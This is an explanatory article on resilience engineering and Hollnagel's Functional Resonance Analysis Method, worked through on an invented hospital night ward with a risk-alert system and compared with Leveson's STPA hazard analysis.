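# Resilience engineering and the Functional Resonance Analysis Method for human-AI systems

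## What are resilience engineering and joint cognitive systems?

Resilience engineering is the study of how systems keep working by adjusting to expected and unexpected conditions. Fourteen safety researchers held its first symposium in October 2004 in Söderköping, Sweden, and researchers in the field have since studied hospitals, air traffic control, power plants, railways and the teams that keep large software services running. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which the psychologist Erik Hollnagel devised to model work, comes out of this field. The analyst describes a job as a set of interdependent activities, then asks how ordinary variation in several of them could combine into a large effect, good or bad.

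FRAM builds on the older idea of a joint cognitive system, in which people and machines form one unit that performs cognitive work, so what matters is how well they perform together. Hollnagel and the American psychologist David Woods developed this idea from the early 1980s, and many of FRAM's assumptions about people, machines and accidents come from that work.

### People and machines as one system

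In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partially melted down while its operators misunderstood what was happening inside it. The safety theories of the day could not explain well how trained people could be so confused in front of their instruments. Baxter's 2011 handbook entry, *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, identifies three problems of the period: computers were making workplaces more complex, industry was using the new technology badly, and the available models were mostly linear and treated people as fairly simple information processors. Hollnagel and Lind (1982), in *Self-Reference as a Problem in the Control of Complex Systems*, thought that neither control theory nor human factors, the discipline that fits work to people, had a workable answer to the new complexity.

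In *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of the 1983 paper that named the field, Hollnagel and Woods (1999) described a human-machine system as a cognitive system, meaning an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. They did not analyze it by breaking it into parts, as one would a mechanism. The operator has a model of the machine, and the machine's design reflects a model of the operator. The designer's job is to make that second model match how the operator thinks, whereas earlier practice had mostly fitted equipment to the body.

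The definition later shifted from knowledge to control. On a university web page, Hollnagel defined a cognitive system as one that can control what it does. People qualify, and so do higher animals, organisations and some machines. A joint cognitive system is two or more systems considered together, at least one of them cognitive, such as a person with a pair of scissors. The definition does not depend on whether the machine thinks. According to a review of the two textbooks that Hollnagel and Woods published in 2005 and 2006, the theory also covers machine-machine systems, so a joint cognitive system need not include a person.

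The established alternative was to divide the labour between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what each does better, and others have been updating the list ever since. People are better at improvising and judging, for example, and machines at repeating and calculating. Assigning each task to the better performer was supposed to give the best overall result. Woods and Hollnagel objected that this works only if a job consists of independent tasks. Usually it doesn't, and automating one task changes the others. A pilot who hands the steering to an autopilot has to know what the autopilot is meant to be doing, notice when it stops doing it, and take over at short notice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made a related point in 1983, that designers who try to remove the operator leave that operator with whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate.

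Under the joint view, designers must still decide which tasks to give the software, but they judge that decision by how the pilot and the autopilot fly the aircraft together, including when the autopilot disconnects. A drawback is that two analysts may define different systems for the same cockpit because, as Baxter notes, the boundary of a joint cognitive system depends on its purpose and on the focus of the analysis.

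In discussing which machines make good partners, Hollnagel and Woods also distinguish artefacts that extend a person's own ability to handle a process from those that stand between the person and the process and interpret it. A person using the second kind may come to know the display better than the process itself. Bade highlights their warning that people are more likely to rely on a computer as an interpreter as its functions become more sophisticated. They were writing about the control-room computers of 2005, but the warning applies at least as well to software that summarises a patient's record.

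### Four modes of control

If control is the mark of a cognitive system, it makes sense to ask how much control the system has at a given moment. Hollnagel's 1993 Contextual Control Model distinguishes four modes, and a cook expecting guests can pass through all of them. The day before, she plans the menu around one guest's allergy and the size of her oven, and thinks about how each dish constrains the others. This is strategic control, which has a long horizon and takes higher goals into account. That evening she follows the recipes step by step, which is tactical control, based on known rules and short plans. When the guests arrive early, she turns to whichever pot is hissing loudest. This is opportunistic control, in which she chooses her next action out of habit or in response to whatever is most conspicuous. When the oil catches fire and she throws the nearest liquid on it, she is in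 scrambled control, the mode in which people hardly plan and make most of their errors.

On Hollnagel's account, the cook moves between modes largely according to how much time she believes she has. A wrong action uses up time and pushes her into a lower mode. A right one brings the goal closer, so she feels less hurried and can move back up. Her competence, the help she gets and the design of her equipment also matter. The same cook can therefore perform very differently ten minutes apart, which is why Hollnagel wanted to explain behaviour by its context and gave up on fixed sequences of mental steps.

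*Testing Hollnagel’s Contextual Control Model*, by Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, reports what they call the first independent test of the model. They had 24 teams of four balance a simulated gas network for about an hour. Some teams shared a room and others worked apart, on one of two kinds of display, and a researcher coded the recordings minute by minute into the four modes. The teams changed mode 280 times, and 275 of those changes were to a neighbouring mode, as Hollnagel had predicted. Teams that shared a room spent more time in tactical control. Those that worked apart with a three-dimensional display spent more time in scrambled control.

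This is decent but limited support for the order of the modes. Three-quarters of the participants were students, and they had an hour's training. A second coder checked only three of the 24 recordings. The two coders' ratings correlated at 0.79, which is good, but they could still have disagreed about particular minutes. Both coders also used Hollnagel's categories from the start, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether there are four modes.

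### From human error to ordinary work

In August 1983, at a NATO conference on human error in Bellagio, Italy, Hollnagel argued that "Human Error" did not refer to anything observable. We can watch a person make a decision, but people call it an error only afterwards, when they compare the action with its outcome. The editors of the conference report left his contribution out of their discussion. Bade says he scoffed when he first read the paper, because he knew his own errors well, but that the argument kept bothering him until he adopted it.

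Woods and Cook make the same case in *Perspectives on Human Error* with a story from astronomy. In 1796 the astronomer Maskelyne dismissed his assistant Kinnebrook because Kinnebrook's observations did not match his own. Another astronomer, Bessel, later studied the case and found systematic factors behind the imprecision that Maskelyne had blamed on his assistant. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen drew the general conclusion in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), which proposed replacing the study of errors with a model of what shapes people's behaviour at work.

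FRAM's central claim is that success and failure have the same source. People at work seldom have all the time, staff and information they would like, so they make approximate adjustments, which are nearly always good enough. Hollnagel (2017), in slides for a talk on health care, likened this to walking through a crowd, where everyone keeps adjusting to what others do or are about to do. Suppose a nurse starts preparing a drug before the written order arrives, because she knows the doctor's habits. On a hundred shifts this saves time and the patient gets the drug sooner. On the next shift the doctor has changed the dose, and the same practice leads her to prepare the wrong one.

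*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) suggests that when a job that usually goes well goes wrong, the difference may lie in passing conditions, such as a headache or a quarrel between two departments, that are gone by the time an investigator arrives. The investigator then reconstructs a cause more than finds one, and cannot remove it, though it may still be possible to control the circumstances that gave rise to it. Whether to call such conditions the cause seems partly a dispute about words. The practical disagreement is over where to look, and the paper recommends starting with how the job usually goes right.

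### Safety-I, Safety-II and the work that people imagine

Hollnagel and colleagues use "Safety-I" for the familiar idea that safety means as few things as possible going wrong, and "Safety-II" for the idea that it means as many things as possible going right. They wrote for health care, after EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2013) had presented the same contrast to aviation. They begin by arguing that when something fails once in 10,000 times, safety managers spend nearly all their effort on the one failure rather than the 9,999 successes. They concede that failures are more common in hospitals, where somewhere between a few and ten percent of inpatients are harmed. They also say that Safety-I treats people mainly as a hazard, because they are the most variable part of the system, while Safety-II treats them as the resource that lets the system cope.

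Hollnagel and colleagues support Safety-II with argument and examples, but they report no measurements from a hospital that adopted it. They make a strong claim and a milder one. The strong claim is that all outcomes depend on variable performance, so nobody can manage safety by constraining normal work. The milder claim is that most adverse events are simple enough for the old methods, and Safety-II is for the growing remainder. They end on the milder claim, which is easier to defend. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who devised the rival method STPA, rejects the contrast between Safety-I and Safety-II. She objects in *Safety III* (2020) that "Safety-I" does not resemble real safety engineering.

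Safety-II also depends on distinguishing work-as-imagined, which is work as planners and procedures describe it, from work-as-done, which is work as people actually carry it out. Hollnagel and colleagues trace the habit of confusing the two to Frederick Taylor's scientific management of the early twentieth century, which used time-and-motion study to break tasks into steps and prescribed the best way to do them. *The ironies of human factors* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) traces the underlying picture of humans as parts of a machine to Newton and to the physician La Mettrie in 1747. In modern hospitals, work-as-imagined and work-as-done can differ greatly. Some publicly funded health systems have more than 2,000 policies formally in force, and a guideline for a complaint as common as asthma can run past fifty pages. Staff who read and applied all of it to every patient would have almost no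 time left for care, so the procedures work only because staff choose which parts to apply.

Work-as-done is hard to determine. Analysts learn about it by watching people work or by interviewing them, and people's descriptions of their own work are partly imagined too.

Hollnagel's 2009 book on the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off explains why people select as they do. People and organisations can rarely be as quick and as careful as the job demands, so they give up some of one for the other, often without noticing. A pharmacist who trusts a colleague's check is making this trade-off, and so is a safety manager who counts the few failures because examining the many successes would take too long. The 2015 white paper adds that thorough planning and reflection today make efficiency possible tomorrow. The explanation is persuasive but a little too easy, because after an accident one can always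 find someone who was too efficient, and the principle can't be used on its own to predict which shortcut will turn out badly.

### What resilience means here

Hollnagel calls a system resilient if it adjusts before, during and after a disturbance so that it can keep functioning. This is broader than the everyday sense of bouncing back, which covers only recovery afterward. Woods uses "robustness" for the ability to handle foreseen challenges. A hospital with a backup generator is robust against power cuts, and one that restores normal service a week after a flood has recovered. A hospital shows resilience if its staff improvise a way to keep the pharmacy open while the water is still rising. Richard Cook, a physician who worked with Woods, proposed living bone as the model for resilience because bone continually builds and dissolves itself according to the loads it bears.

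Hollnagel breaks resilient performance down into four abilities, which are to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. For an emergency department, responding means knowing what to do when a bus crash brings in twenty patients at once. Monitoring means watching for whatever could soon become a problem, such as a shortage of free beds. Learning means drawing the right lessons from experience, including shifts on which nothing much happened. Anticipating means thinking further ahead, for example to next winter's influenza or the closure of a neighbouring hospital. An organisation can be good at one ability and poor at another, as when a department handles emergencies well but never makes time to discuss why the same ones recur.

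Hollnagel and Woods have worked together since 1979 but have different interests. Hollnagel was the principal author of the theoretical volume of their textbook, and Woods of the volume of cases. Hollnagel studies everyday performance under both expected and unexpected conditions, and he would count a ward's smooth handling of a busy Monday as resilience. Woods is more interested in what happens when a surprise pushes a system past its limits. He has catalogued how adaptive systems fail there, by running out of capacity, having parts that work at cross-purposes, or sticking to habits that used to serve them. His terms brittleness and graceful extensibility describe how badly or how well a system behaves beyond its limits. FRAM is Hollnagel's method, so a FRAM analysis starts from how the work goes on an ordinary day.

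## How does a FRAM analysis work?

Hollnagel first described FRAM in a 2004 book as a way to explain accidents. Its name changed in Hollnagel (2008), *From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)*. By his 2012 book, FRAM had become a general method for modelling what people and machines have to do for ordinary work to succeed. Analysts can use it to study a past accident, current work, or a planned change.

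Because of this wider purpose, a FRAM analyst models an ordinary day first, and only then asks why one occasion turned out differently. Investigators who use older methods start with a model of how accidents happen, such as a chain of causes or a row of barriers with holes in them, and look for the parts of that model. FRAM still assumes something about what matters in a system, because analysts must describe every activity by the same six characteristics, though Hollnagel (2018) accepts that another set might work. He therefore goes a little too far when he claims, in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, a handbook for his courses, that starting from ordinary work leaves FRAM with no built-in model of how systems work.

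### Four principles

Two of FRAM's principles come straight from resilience engineering. One is the equivalence of successes and failures, the claim that both have the same source. This makes it hard to fix a failure by removing its cause, because the same cause also produces successes. For example, a ban on preparing drugs before the written order arrives would also lose the time this practice saves on other shifts. The other principle is approximate adjustment, which Hollnagel applies to a hospital's managers and planners as much as to its nurses.

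According to the principle of emergence, the variation in a single activity is seldom big enough to cause an accident, or even to be called a failure, but variations in several activities can combine to produce a disproportionately large outcome. Hollnagel (2013), in *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment*, a study for the Swedish nuclear regulator, calls an outcome emergent if nobody could predict it from knowledge of the system's components. This definition is hard to reconcile with using FRAM to predict outcomes. In practice, analysts only look for places where variations could combine, without claiming to know that they will.

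Functional resonance is Hollnagel's account of how the variations combine, by analogy with resonance in physics. Small pushes on a swing build up a large movement when they match its natural frequency. Hollnagel defines functional resonance as noticeable variability that can arise when several approximate adjustments coincide. He chose "functional" over "stochastic" because people behave with some regularity and respond to each other in familiar ways, so the coincidences are not pure chance. The analogy is loose, because a hospital ward has no natural frequency and a single coincidence there can have a large effect without the repeated pushes a swing needs.

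### Functions and their six aspects

The 2018 handbook divides an analysis into four steps. The analyst identifies the functions and describes each by its aspects, characterises how the output of each function varies, looks for places where the variations could combine, and recommends how to manage them. *FRAM* (Hollnagel, 2017) adds a step 0, in which the analyst decides what the model is for.

Suppose the activity is caring for patients who may be getting worse on a hospital ward at night. Nurses measure each patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure and temperature at set times and enter the readings on a computer. Software combines them into a risk score and alerts the nurses when a score passes a threshold. A nurse then assesses the patient and, if worried, calls a response team of critical-care staff. The ward is invented, but *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for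 the primary care management* (McNab, Freestone and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar model of a real system, in which doctors, nurses and telephone advisers in one Scottish health region deal with patients who may have sepsis.

A function is whatever people, an organisation or a technical system must do to produce a result, and the analyst names it with a verb. The ward has four main functions: to record vital signs, to calculate the risk score, to assess the patient and to call the response team. The name does not specify who does the work or how. If a nurse used to add up the score on paper and software now does it, the function is the same, though its output may vary in new ways. Hollnagel recommends starting with four to six functions, in any order, and covering the whole activity before detailing any one part.

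The analyst then describes each function by up to six aspects.

- Input is what starts the function, or what the function works on. The risk alert starts the nurse's assessment.
- Output is the result, which Hollnagel describes as a change of state. After the nurse has recorded the vital signs, the computer holds readings that it did not hold before.
- A precondition must be true before the function begins, but does not start it. On this ward the response team wants readings less than an hour old before it comes.
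- A resource is something the function needs or uses up while it is going on. Hollnagel separates resources that run out, such as blood plasma in a transfusion, from "execution conditions" that do not, such as a surgeon's skill.
- Control is whatever supervises or regulates the function. It can be a procedure, an algorithm, or only what colleagues expect. The alert threshold is a control on the risk score.
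- Time covers deadlines, durations and the order of events. Nurses on this ward have thirty minutes to answer an alert.

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is an aspect of the other. Patriarca (2021), in *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management*, gives an example from neurosurgery, where the anaesthetist must remove the patient's breathing tube before filling in the anaesthetic report, so the output of the first function is a precondition of the second. Analysts must give every function under study at least an input and an output, but they need not fill in all six aspects. A model with only inputs and outputs is an ordinary flow chart. To tell an input from a precondition, analysts check whether it starts the function, though Hollnagel thinks a wrong label does little harm as long as the item is somewhere in the model.

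The harder part is finding out what people actually do. Hollnagel suggests interviewing staff at their place of work, two at a time if possible, and asking questions such as how they know they can begin and what they do when something is missing. On the ward, the written procedure mentions only the alert as the signal to assess a patient. A nurse might add that she sometimes starts an assessment because a patient looks wrong while she is taking his blood pressure. The analyst then adds "nurse's concern" to the model as a second output of recording vital signs and a second input to the assessment.

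McNab and colleagues found a similar gap between procedure and practice. They interviewed 22 members of staff in fifteen sessions, some of them with groups. A nurse on the telephone advice line said she no longer consulted the algorithm meant to guide her questions. She asked callers to hold the phone near the patient so that she could hear the breathing. The researchers also examined hospital admission records.

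For the ward, the interviews and the procedure together might give this model:

| Aspect | To record vital signs | To calculate the risk score | To assess the patient | To call the response team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Observations due | Vital signs recorded | Risk alert; nurse's concern | Decision to call |
| Output | Vital signs recorded; nurse's concern | Risk alert | Decision to call | Response team called |
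| Precondition | – | – | – | Vital signs recorded |
| Resource | Nurses on shift | – | Nurses on shift; vital signs recorded | – |
| Control | – | Alert threshold | – | – |
| Time | – | – | Thirty-minute limit | – |

### Background functions and the software

Several entries in the table still lack a source or a use. For example, none of the four functions provides the nurses on shift, and none uses the response team once someone has called it. Hollnagel requires every aspect to come from the output of some function, and every output to be used by some function.

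A free program, the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV), checks this automatically. *Instructions for use of the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV)* (Hollnagel and Hill, 2020) covers a version with installers for Windows and Mac. The program draws each function as a hexagon with one aspect at each corner. Analysts cannot draw the connecting lines. The program adds a line when they give the same name to an output of one function and an aspect of another, and it marks any unmatched aspect with a red ring. In Hollnagel's teaching example, a model of making cup noodles, "2-3 minutes" gets a red ring because no function produces it, so he adds the function of reading the instructions on the lid.

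On the ward, the analyst would add four more functions to clear the red rings. "To schedule observations" produces the signal that a round is due. "To staff the ward" produces the nurses on shift. "To set the alert threshold" produces both the threshold and the thirty-minute limit, since the same committee decides both. "To treat the patient" receives the response team. The model would then have eight functions, twelve couplings and no red rings.

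The model could keep growing, because somebody must also train the nurses and appoint the committee. To stop this, Hollnagel distinguishes foreground functions, whose variation the analyst studies, from background functions, which the analyst assumes are stable during the activity. The four added functions are background functions. FMV treats any function that has only outputs, or only inputs, as a background function. McNab and colleagues' model of sepsis care had 14 foreground and 17 background functions, and the local staff who reviewed it thought ten of the background functions were worth discussing.

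A function can be stable and still be inadequate. Two nurses may be too few for the ward all night, and the threshold may be badly chosen, but neither changes between midnight and six. If the hospital regularly moved one of the nurses elsewhere at two in the morning, staffing would belong in the foreground, and the analyst would have to describe how the hospital decides whom to move. Hollnagel similarly advises that a fixed control can go in the background, but one that is active and adapts should go in the foreground. If the software adjusted its own threshold as it received new data, the threshold would therefore need its own inputs and controls in the model.

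A model without red rings can still be wrong, because the check shows only that every named item has a source and a destination. An analyst who forgot the nurse's concern would get no warning. Hollnagel therefore suggests showing the model to people who know the work but did not help with the analysis. Two teams may also model the same ward differently. Hollnagel treats the descriptions in the table as the real model and the diagram as a picture of it. The positions of the hexagons and the lines between them do not represent a sequence of events.

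Another tool, the FRAM Model Interpreter, runs through the model step by step and can find functions that would wait for each other forever. By default, a function produces its output only when all its aspects are present. The ward's nurse would then assess a patient only when she had both an alert and a concern of her own, so the analyst has to change the setting for that input from "all" to "any".

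### How an output varies

The second step is to examine variability in the outputs of functions. A nurse may take readings in a different order every night, but if the same figures reach the computer at the same time, the difference does not affect anyone else. Hollnagel identifies three sources of variability. Internal variability comes from whoever or whatever carries out the function, as when a nurse is tired. External variability comes from the surroundings, such as a noisy ward or an impatient manager. Upstream variability comes from the outputs of functions that have already taken place. Hollnagel considers this the main source, and functional resonance depends on it.

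Hollnagel also assumes by default that human functions vary often and widely, organisational ones slowly but widely, and technological ones hardly at all under normal conditions. The last assumption suits a thermometer better than the ward's software, which can give a healthy patient a high score even when it works perfectly. He notes that software can be so complicated that nobody really knows how it works, and he wants analysts to drop the default when they have reason to.

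The 2013 study used a more formal procedure to analyse the merger of two reactor units' organisations at the Swedish nuclear plant Ringhals. Hollnagel rated eleven working conditions as adequate, inadequate or unpredictable, and used a table to convert each rating into a likely degree of variability. Adequate conditions meant small variability and unpredictable ones high variability, except that unpredictable time pressure counted as very high. He rated resources, training, communication and available time as inadequate for the period shortly after the merger. He offered the ratings only as an illustration and invited argument about them. In the later handbook he leaves the judgement to the analysis team.

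The team describes each output by its timing and precision. An output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. Precision depends on who receives the output. "Breathing a bit fast" is precise enough for a colleague who is about to look at the patient, but the software needs a number. Teams that want more detail can also record whether an output was too strong or too weak, went to the wrong person or came in the wrong order.

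In the ward model, the analyst might write that vital signs are often late but precise, because the nurses measure carefully and type slowly. This is potential variability, meaning what could happen on any night. Actual variability is what happens, or what one should expect, under particular conditions. Hollnagel advises describing potential variability first, so that one memorable incident does not decide what the team looks for. McNab and colleagues found variation in the output of all fourteen of their foreground functions. For instance, the urgency that the telephone service assigned to patients was not associated with whether a hospital later admitted them with suspected sepsis.

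### How variability passes from one function to the next

In the third step, the analyst traces how variability spreads through the couplings between functions. Hollnagel's general rule for precision is that a precise output does not increase the variability of the function that receives it and may even reduce it. An acceptable output requires some adjustment, so it may increase variability. An imprecise output requires someone to interpret it or check it against other information, which takes time and attention that the receiving function needed for its own work. Hollnagel is less definite about timing, noting only that an output that does not arrive on time can affect the next function in several ways.

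What those ways are depends on which aspect the output supplies. His definitions of the aspects make it possible to work this out for the ward:

| The output serves as | Ward example | If it comes late | If it is imprecise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The alert that starts the assessment | The nurse starts late and may hurry | She has to find out what the alert is about |
| Precondition | The vital signs that the response team wants before it comes | The caller waits, or phones without them | The caller measures again |
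| Resource | The vital signs that the nurse consults during the assessment | She relies on what she can see | She has to compare the figures with the patient |
| Control | The threshold that regulates the score | The software goes on using the old threshold | Alerts come too often or too seldom |
| Time | The thirty-minute limit on answering alerts | Nurses answer at their own pace until they hear of it | Nurses interpret the limit differently |

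The rows on control and time matter only if the analyst treats setting the threshold as a foreground function. Most of the effects in the table amplify variability. Variability is damped when an output is on time and precise, or when the person who receives a poor output has enough slack to correct it. The same adjustment can both damp and amplify variability. For example, a caller who measures again restores the precision of the readings but delays the call.

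An output can also come too early. If a nurse takes vital signs well before the round, the early timing does no harm when they are used as a resource. But by the time someone wants to call the response team, the readings may be too old to meet the precondition for calling it.

Damping also depends on familiarity. Hollnagel expects that in a stable workplace people learn how their colleagues usually adjust, and fit their own adjustments to that. For example, a nurse can learn to allow for a night doctor who always sounds unconcerned on the phone, but she can't do this on her first shift there. When staff or demands keep changing, people's adjustments no longer match, and the same small variations are more likely to cause trouble.

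Hollnagel suggests looking first at functions that have many couplings. Five of the ward's twelve couplings lead into the nurse's assessment, more than into any other function. This is only a first hint, because a function with many couplings may still be steady. The rest of the analysis in the 2018 handbook is manual, since Hollnagel knew of no accepted way to express variability in numbers. Patriarca notes that manual analysis may soon stop working for large systems, which is one reason researchers have turned to simulation.

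### Two nights on the ward

The table of aspects shows which functions can be coupled. To describe a particular occasion, the analyst makes an instantiation, which contains only the couplings that become active under given conditions. Hollnagel wants analysts to look for resonance only in instantiations. FMV can record an instantiation as analysts reason through it and play it back to colleagues.

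On an ordinary night, a nurse takes readings from the patient in bed nine at 02:10 and enters them at once. The alert appears, she answers it within five minutes, and by 02:25 the response team is on its way.

On another night the same nurse measures the patient at 02:10 but writes the readings on paper, as she does when the ward is busy, and enters them with some others at 02:30. The software works as designed and alerts her immediately. She is helping another patient to turn over and reaches bed nine at 02:55, still within the thirty-minute limit. She can see that he is worse, decides by 03:00 that he needs the response team, and phones at 03:05. The team's nurse is on another call and rings back ten minutes later to ask for the readings. They are now 65 minutes old and the team wants them less than an hour old, so the ward nurse has to fetch the equipment and measure again. The team sets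 off at 03:30, more than an hour later than on the ordinary night.

Three functions varied: the readings were entered twenty minutes late, the nurse took twenty minutes longer than usual to answer the alert, and the phone call took ten minutes longer. These delays add up to fifty minutes, but the patient waited 65 minutes longer. The other fifteen went to measuring him again, which was necessary only because all three delays fell on the same night. If any one of them had not occurred, the readings would have been 45 or 55 minutes old, and the team would have accepted them. The delayed phone call would have added ten minutes on its own, but it added 25 on top of the other two delays.

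Ordinary causal language can correctly describe the extra delay as the result of three jointly sufficient causes, so the example doesn't need a new kind of causation. FRAM's advantage here is practical. An investigator looking for a failure would find none, since the nurse met her time limit and the software did what it should, but the model shows the coupling that matters. Three functions use the vital signs, so a late entry delays the alert and also leaves less time before the readings are too old for the call.

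Suppose the ward is just as busy and the team's phone just as slow, but at 02:10 the nurse asks the patient where he is and he gives a muddled answer. She stops the round and assesses him immediately. By 02:20 she has decided to call, and at 02:25 she phones. The team's nurse rings back at 02:35, and the ward nurse reads out the 25-minute-old readings from her slip of paper. The team sets off 55 minutes earlier than on the bad night.

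In this instantiation the nurse's concern starts the assessment, and the alert plays no part because the software has not received the readings yet. Strictly, the precondition is not met either, since the vital signs are on paper, not in the computer. Hollnagel lists a function going ahead without its preconditions among the possible results of variability. The nurse's adjustment damps the variation that would have passed through the late entry, but because she has left the round half finished, the remaining patients' readings go in later than usual. If one of them had also been getting worse, the same decision would have delayed that patient's alert.

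### Managing the variability

In the last step, the analyst recommends how to monitor and manage the variability. Hollnagel allows for both reducing variability that may lead to unwanted results and encouraging variability that leads to good ones. The means include indicators, barriers and changes to the design of the work.

The hospital could have nurses enter readings at the bedside, or give the response team a second phone line. Either would have prevented the repeat measurement on the bad night. It could also track how long readings wait on paper, which would show the problem growing before it harmed a patient. To encourage the useful variation, it could accept a nurse's concern as sufficient reason to call the team, with or without a score. A rule that nurses may call only after an alert would make their behaviour more uniform but remove the coupling that helped the patient on the good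 night.

Each recommendation changes the model, so the analyst should run the instantiations again with the change included. If entering data at the bedside adds two minutes per patient, a nurse with fifteen patients finishes half an hour later. McNab and colleagues used their model in this way. Six local staff with clinical and management roles compared interviewees' suggested improvements with the model of current work, and agreed on a set of changes to sepsis care. The study ended there, so it did not test whether the changes improved patient outcomes.

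## How does FRAM differ from STPA, and what does each find?

A hospital that wanted a safer night ward could also have used System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), Leveson's hazard analysis method. STPA and FRAM analysts agree that accidents can happen when no part of a system has failed, so both study how the parts interact. An STPA analyst looks for ways in which people, rules or machines could fail to control a hazard. A FRAM analyst looks for ways in which ordinary variations could add up while every control works as designed. The published comparisons do not show that FRAM finds hazards that STPA misses, and the ward example gives some reason to doubt that it does.

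### Safety as a problem of control

STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a controller (a person, organisation or program) acts on a process and receives feedback about the result, forming a control loop. For example, a doctor prescribes a drug and then checks whether the patient has improved. Each controller relies on a model of the process, meaning its current beliefs or data about it, and that model can be out of date. An accident happens when the loops together do not keep the system out of a dangerous state. Leveson uses "control" broadly, to include written policies and physical designs such as tubes that cannot fit the wrong connector.

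One of Leveson's examples is a real case in which a nurse did not give a patient a drug before surgery and the patient was harmed. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and nothing had gone wrong. This operation was new to the hospital and required the drug, but nobody had told the nurse. The handover between doctor and nurse did not cover the drug, the electronic record did not specify who should give it, and everyone thought someone else was giving it. Investigators used Leveson's approach only after the third such case, and traced the omission to these gaps. Leveson thinks a traditional inquiry would have named the nurse as the root cause.

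STPA also covers controls that work as their designers intended but are still inadequate. The usual contrast, in which STPA is for failed controls and FRAM for controls that work, is therefore too simple. When an Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw, for example, its software kept the pilots from using the reverse thrusters to slow it down. Leveson points out that the crew and the software both did exactly what their instructions required, and she blames the design of the system.

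### The ward in four steps

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022), a study based on interviews with 30 practitioners about managing the risks of machine-learning systems, describes the four steps of STPA. The analyst first identifies the losses that matter to the people affected and the hazards that could lead to them. In *A Systems Approach to Safety and Cybersecurity*, Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions around it are at their worst. On the ward, the loss is a death or injury that earlier treatment would have prevented. One hazard is that a patient is getting worse and the response team has not set off within an hour of the first abnormal reading. Another is that the team is busy with a patient who does not need it.

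The hospital has to choose that hour, but a FRAM analyst can describe how the team's departure time varies without deciding the latest acceptable time.

In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure. The committee that sets the alert rules sends commands to the software and the nurses, the software sends commands to the nurses, and the nurses send commands to the response team. Feedback goes the other way. The nurse gets readings from the patient, the software gets them from the nurse, and the team calls the nurse back. The drawing shows that the committee gets no feedback on how its rules work at night. The FRAM model did not show this because the analyst had made the committee's work a background function, which may have only outputs.

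The third step is to go through the commands in this structure and ask how each could be unsafe. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, list four ways, which produce this table for two of the ward's commands:

| | The software alerts a nurse | The nurse calls the response team |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | A patient is getting worse and no alert appears | The nurse waits and watches when the patient needs critical care |
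| Given when it is unsafe | The alert draws her to a stable patient while another gets worse | The team comes to a stable patient while someone else needs it |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The alert comes long after the measurement | The call comes too late for the team to set off within the hour |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The alert clears before anyone has answered it | The nurse hangs up before the team has accepted the call |

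In the fourth step, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe command could come about. For example, the late call can happen even when nobody breaks a rule. The nurse's thirty minutes start with the alert, which comes only when the readings are in the computer. If she uses all thirty, takes five more to assess the patient and five to get to the phone, and then waits ten for the team to ring back, fifty minutes have passed since the alert. If the readings had also waited on paper for more than ten minutes before being entered, they are now over an hour old and the team will not accept them. One remedy is to count the thirty minutes from the measurement, which would also give nurses a reason to enter readings promptly.

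### Where the two analyses part

This is the bad night from the FRAM analysis, found by a different method. A FRAM analyst would call it the resonance of three ordinary delays, while an STPA analyst would call it inadequate control, because the hospital put a limit on the wrong interval. As far as I can see, they would agree on all the facts about the night.

The STPA analyst needed some skill to find the combined effect of the delays. The steps led her to consider a late call, but none required her to add up delays that are harmless individually. She could have written a separate scenario for each delay and found that none made the readings too old. The FRAM diagram makes the combination easier to notice because three lines leave the same output, although a careful control diagram would also show the readings going to the nurse, the software and the team.

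The STPA analyst also found problems that the FRAM model left out, such as an alert that clears by itself and a team that is away with the wrong patient. A FRAM analyst could have added both. The STPA analyst found them because the method requires considering four kinds of unsafe action for every command, whether or not anyone on the ward has mentioned them.

The FRAM analyst records a benefit that is harder to fit into STPA. On the good night, the nurse broke off her round to assess a confused patient. An STPA analyst who treated the round as a command would list this under "stopped too soon", since the other patients' readings then came late. The entry would be correct, but the table has no place for the help the confused patient received. A hospital that acted on the table alone might forbid nurses to break off a round. The FRAM analyst records both the delay and the help, so the hospital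 can see what patients would lose under the ban.

### What the direct comparisons can show

Few researchers have applied both methods to the same system, and even fewer have done so in a way that could show which one finds more. *Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun and Li, 2021) compares FRAM and STPA with two traditional methods on automatic emergency braking, in which sensors detect an obstacle, the car warns the driver, and the brakes come on partly or fully. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team asks how each part of a process could deviate from the design. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part could fail and score how severe, likely and detectable the failure would be.

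The study evaluated the methods using a theory of why people accept and use new technology. The theory suits the question of which method carmakers could put into practice, and it led the researchers to discuss each method's advantages and ways of combining them. It cannot reliably show whether FRAM finds a braking hazard that STPA misses, because engineers may prefer a method that overlooks hazards to a thorough one that takes weeks. Answering that question would require a list of hazards established by other means, such as crash records or a large panel of experts, and a count of how many each method found.

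Sulaman and colleagues did compare hazards, but only for FMEA and STPA, on a similar system that warns of a collision and then brakes. They found similar results with both methods, even though FMEA starts from the failures of single components and STPA from control of the whole system. Sulaman had led the earlier study that supplied the STPA results, so knowledge of one analysis may have influenced the other. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that two methods must find different hazards because their theories differ.

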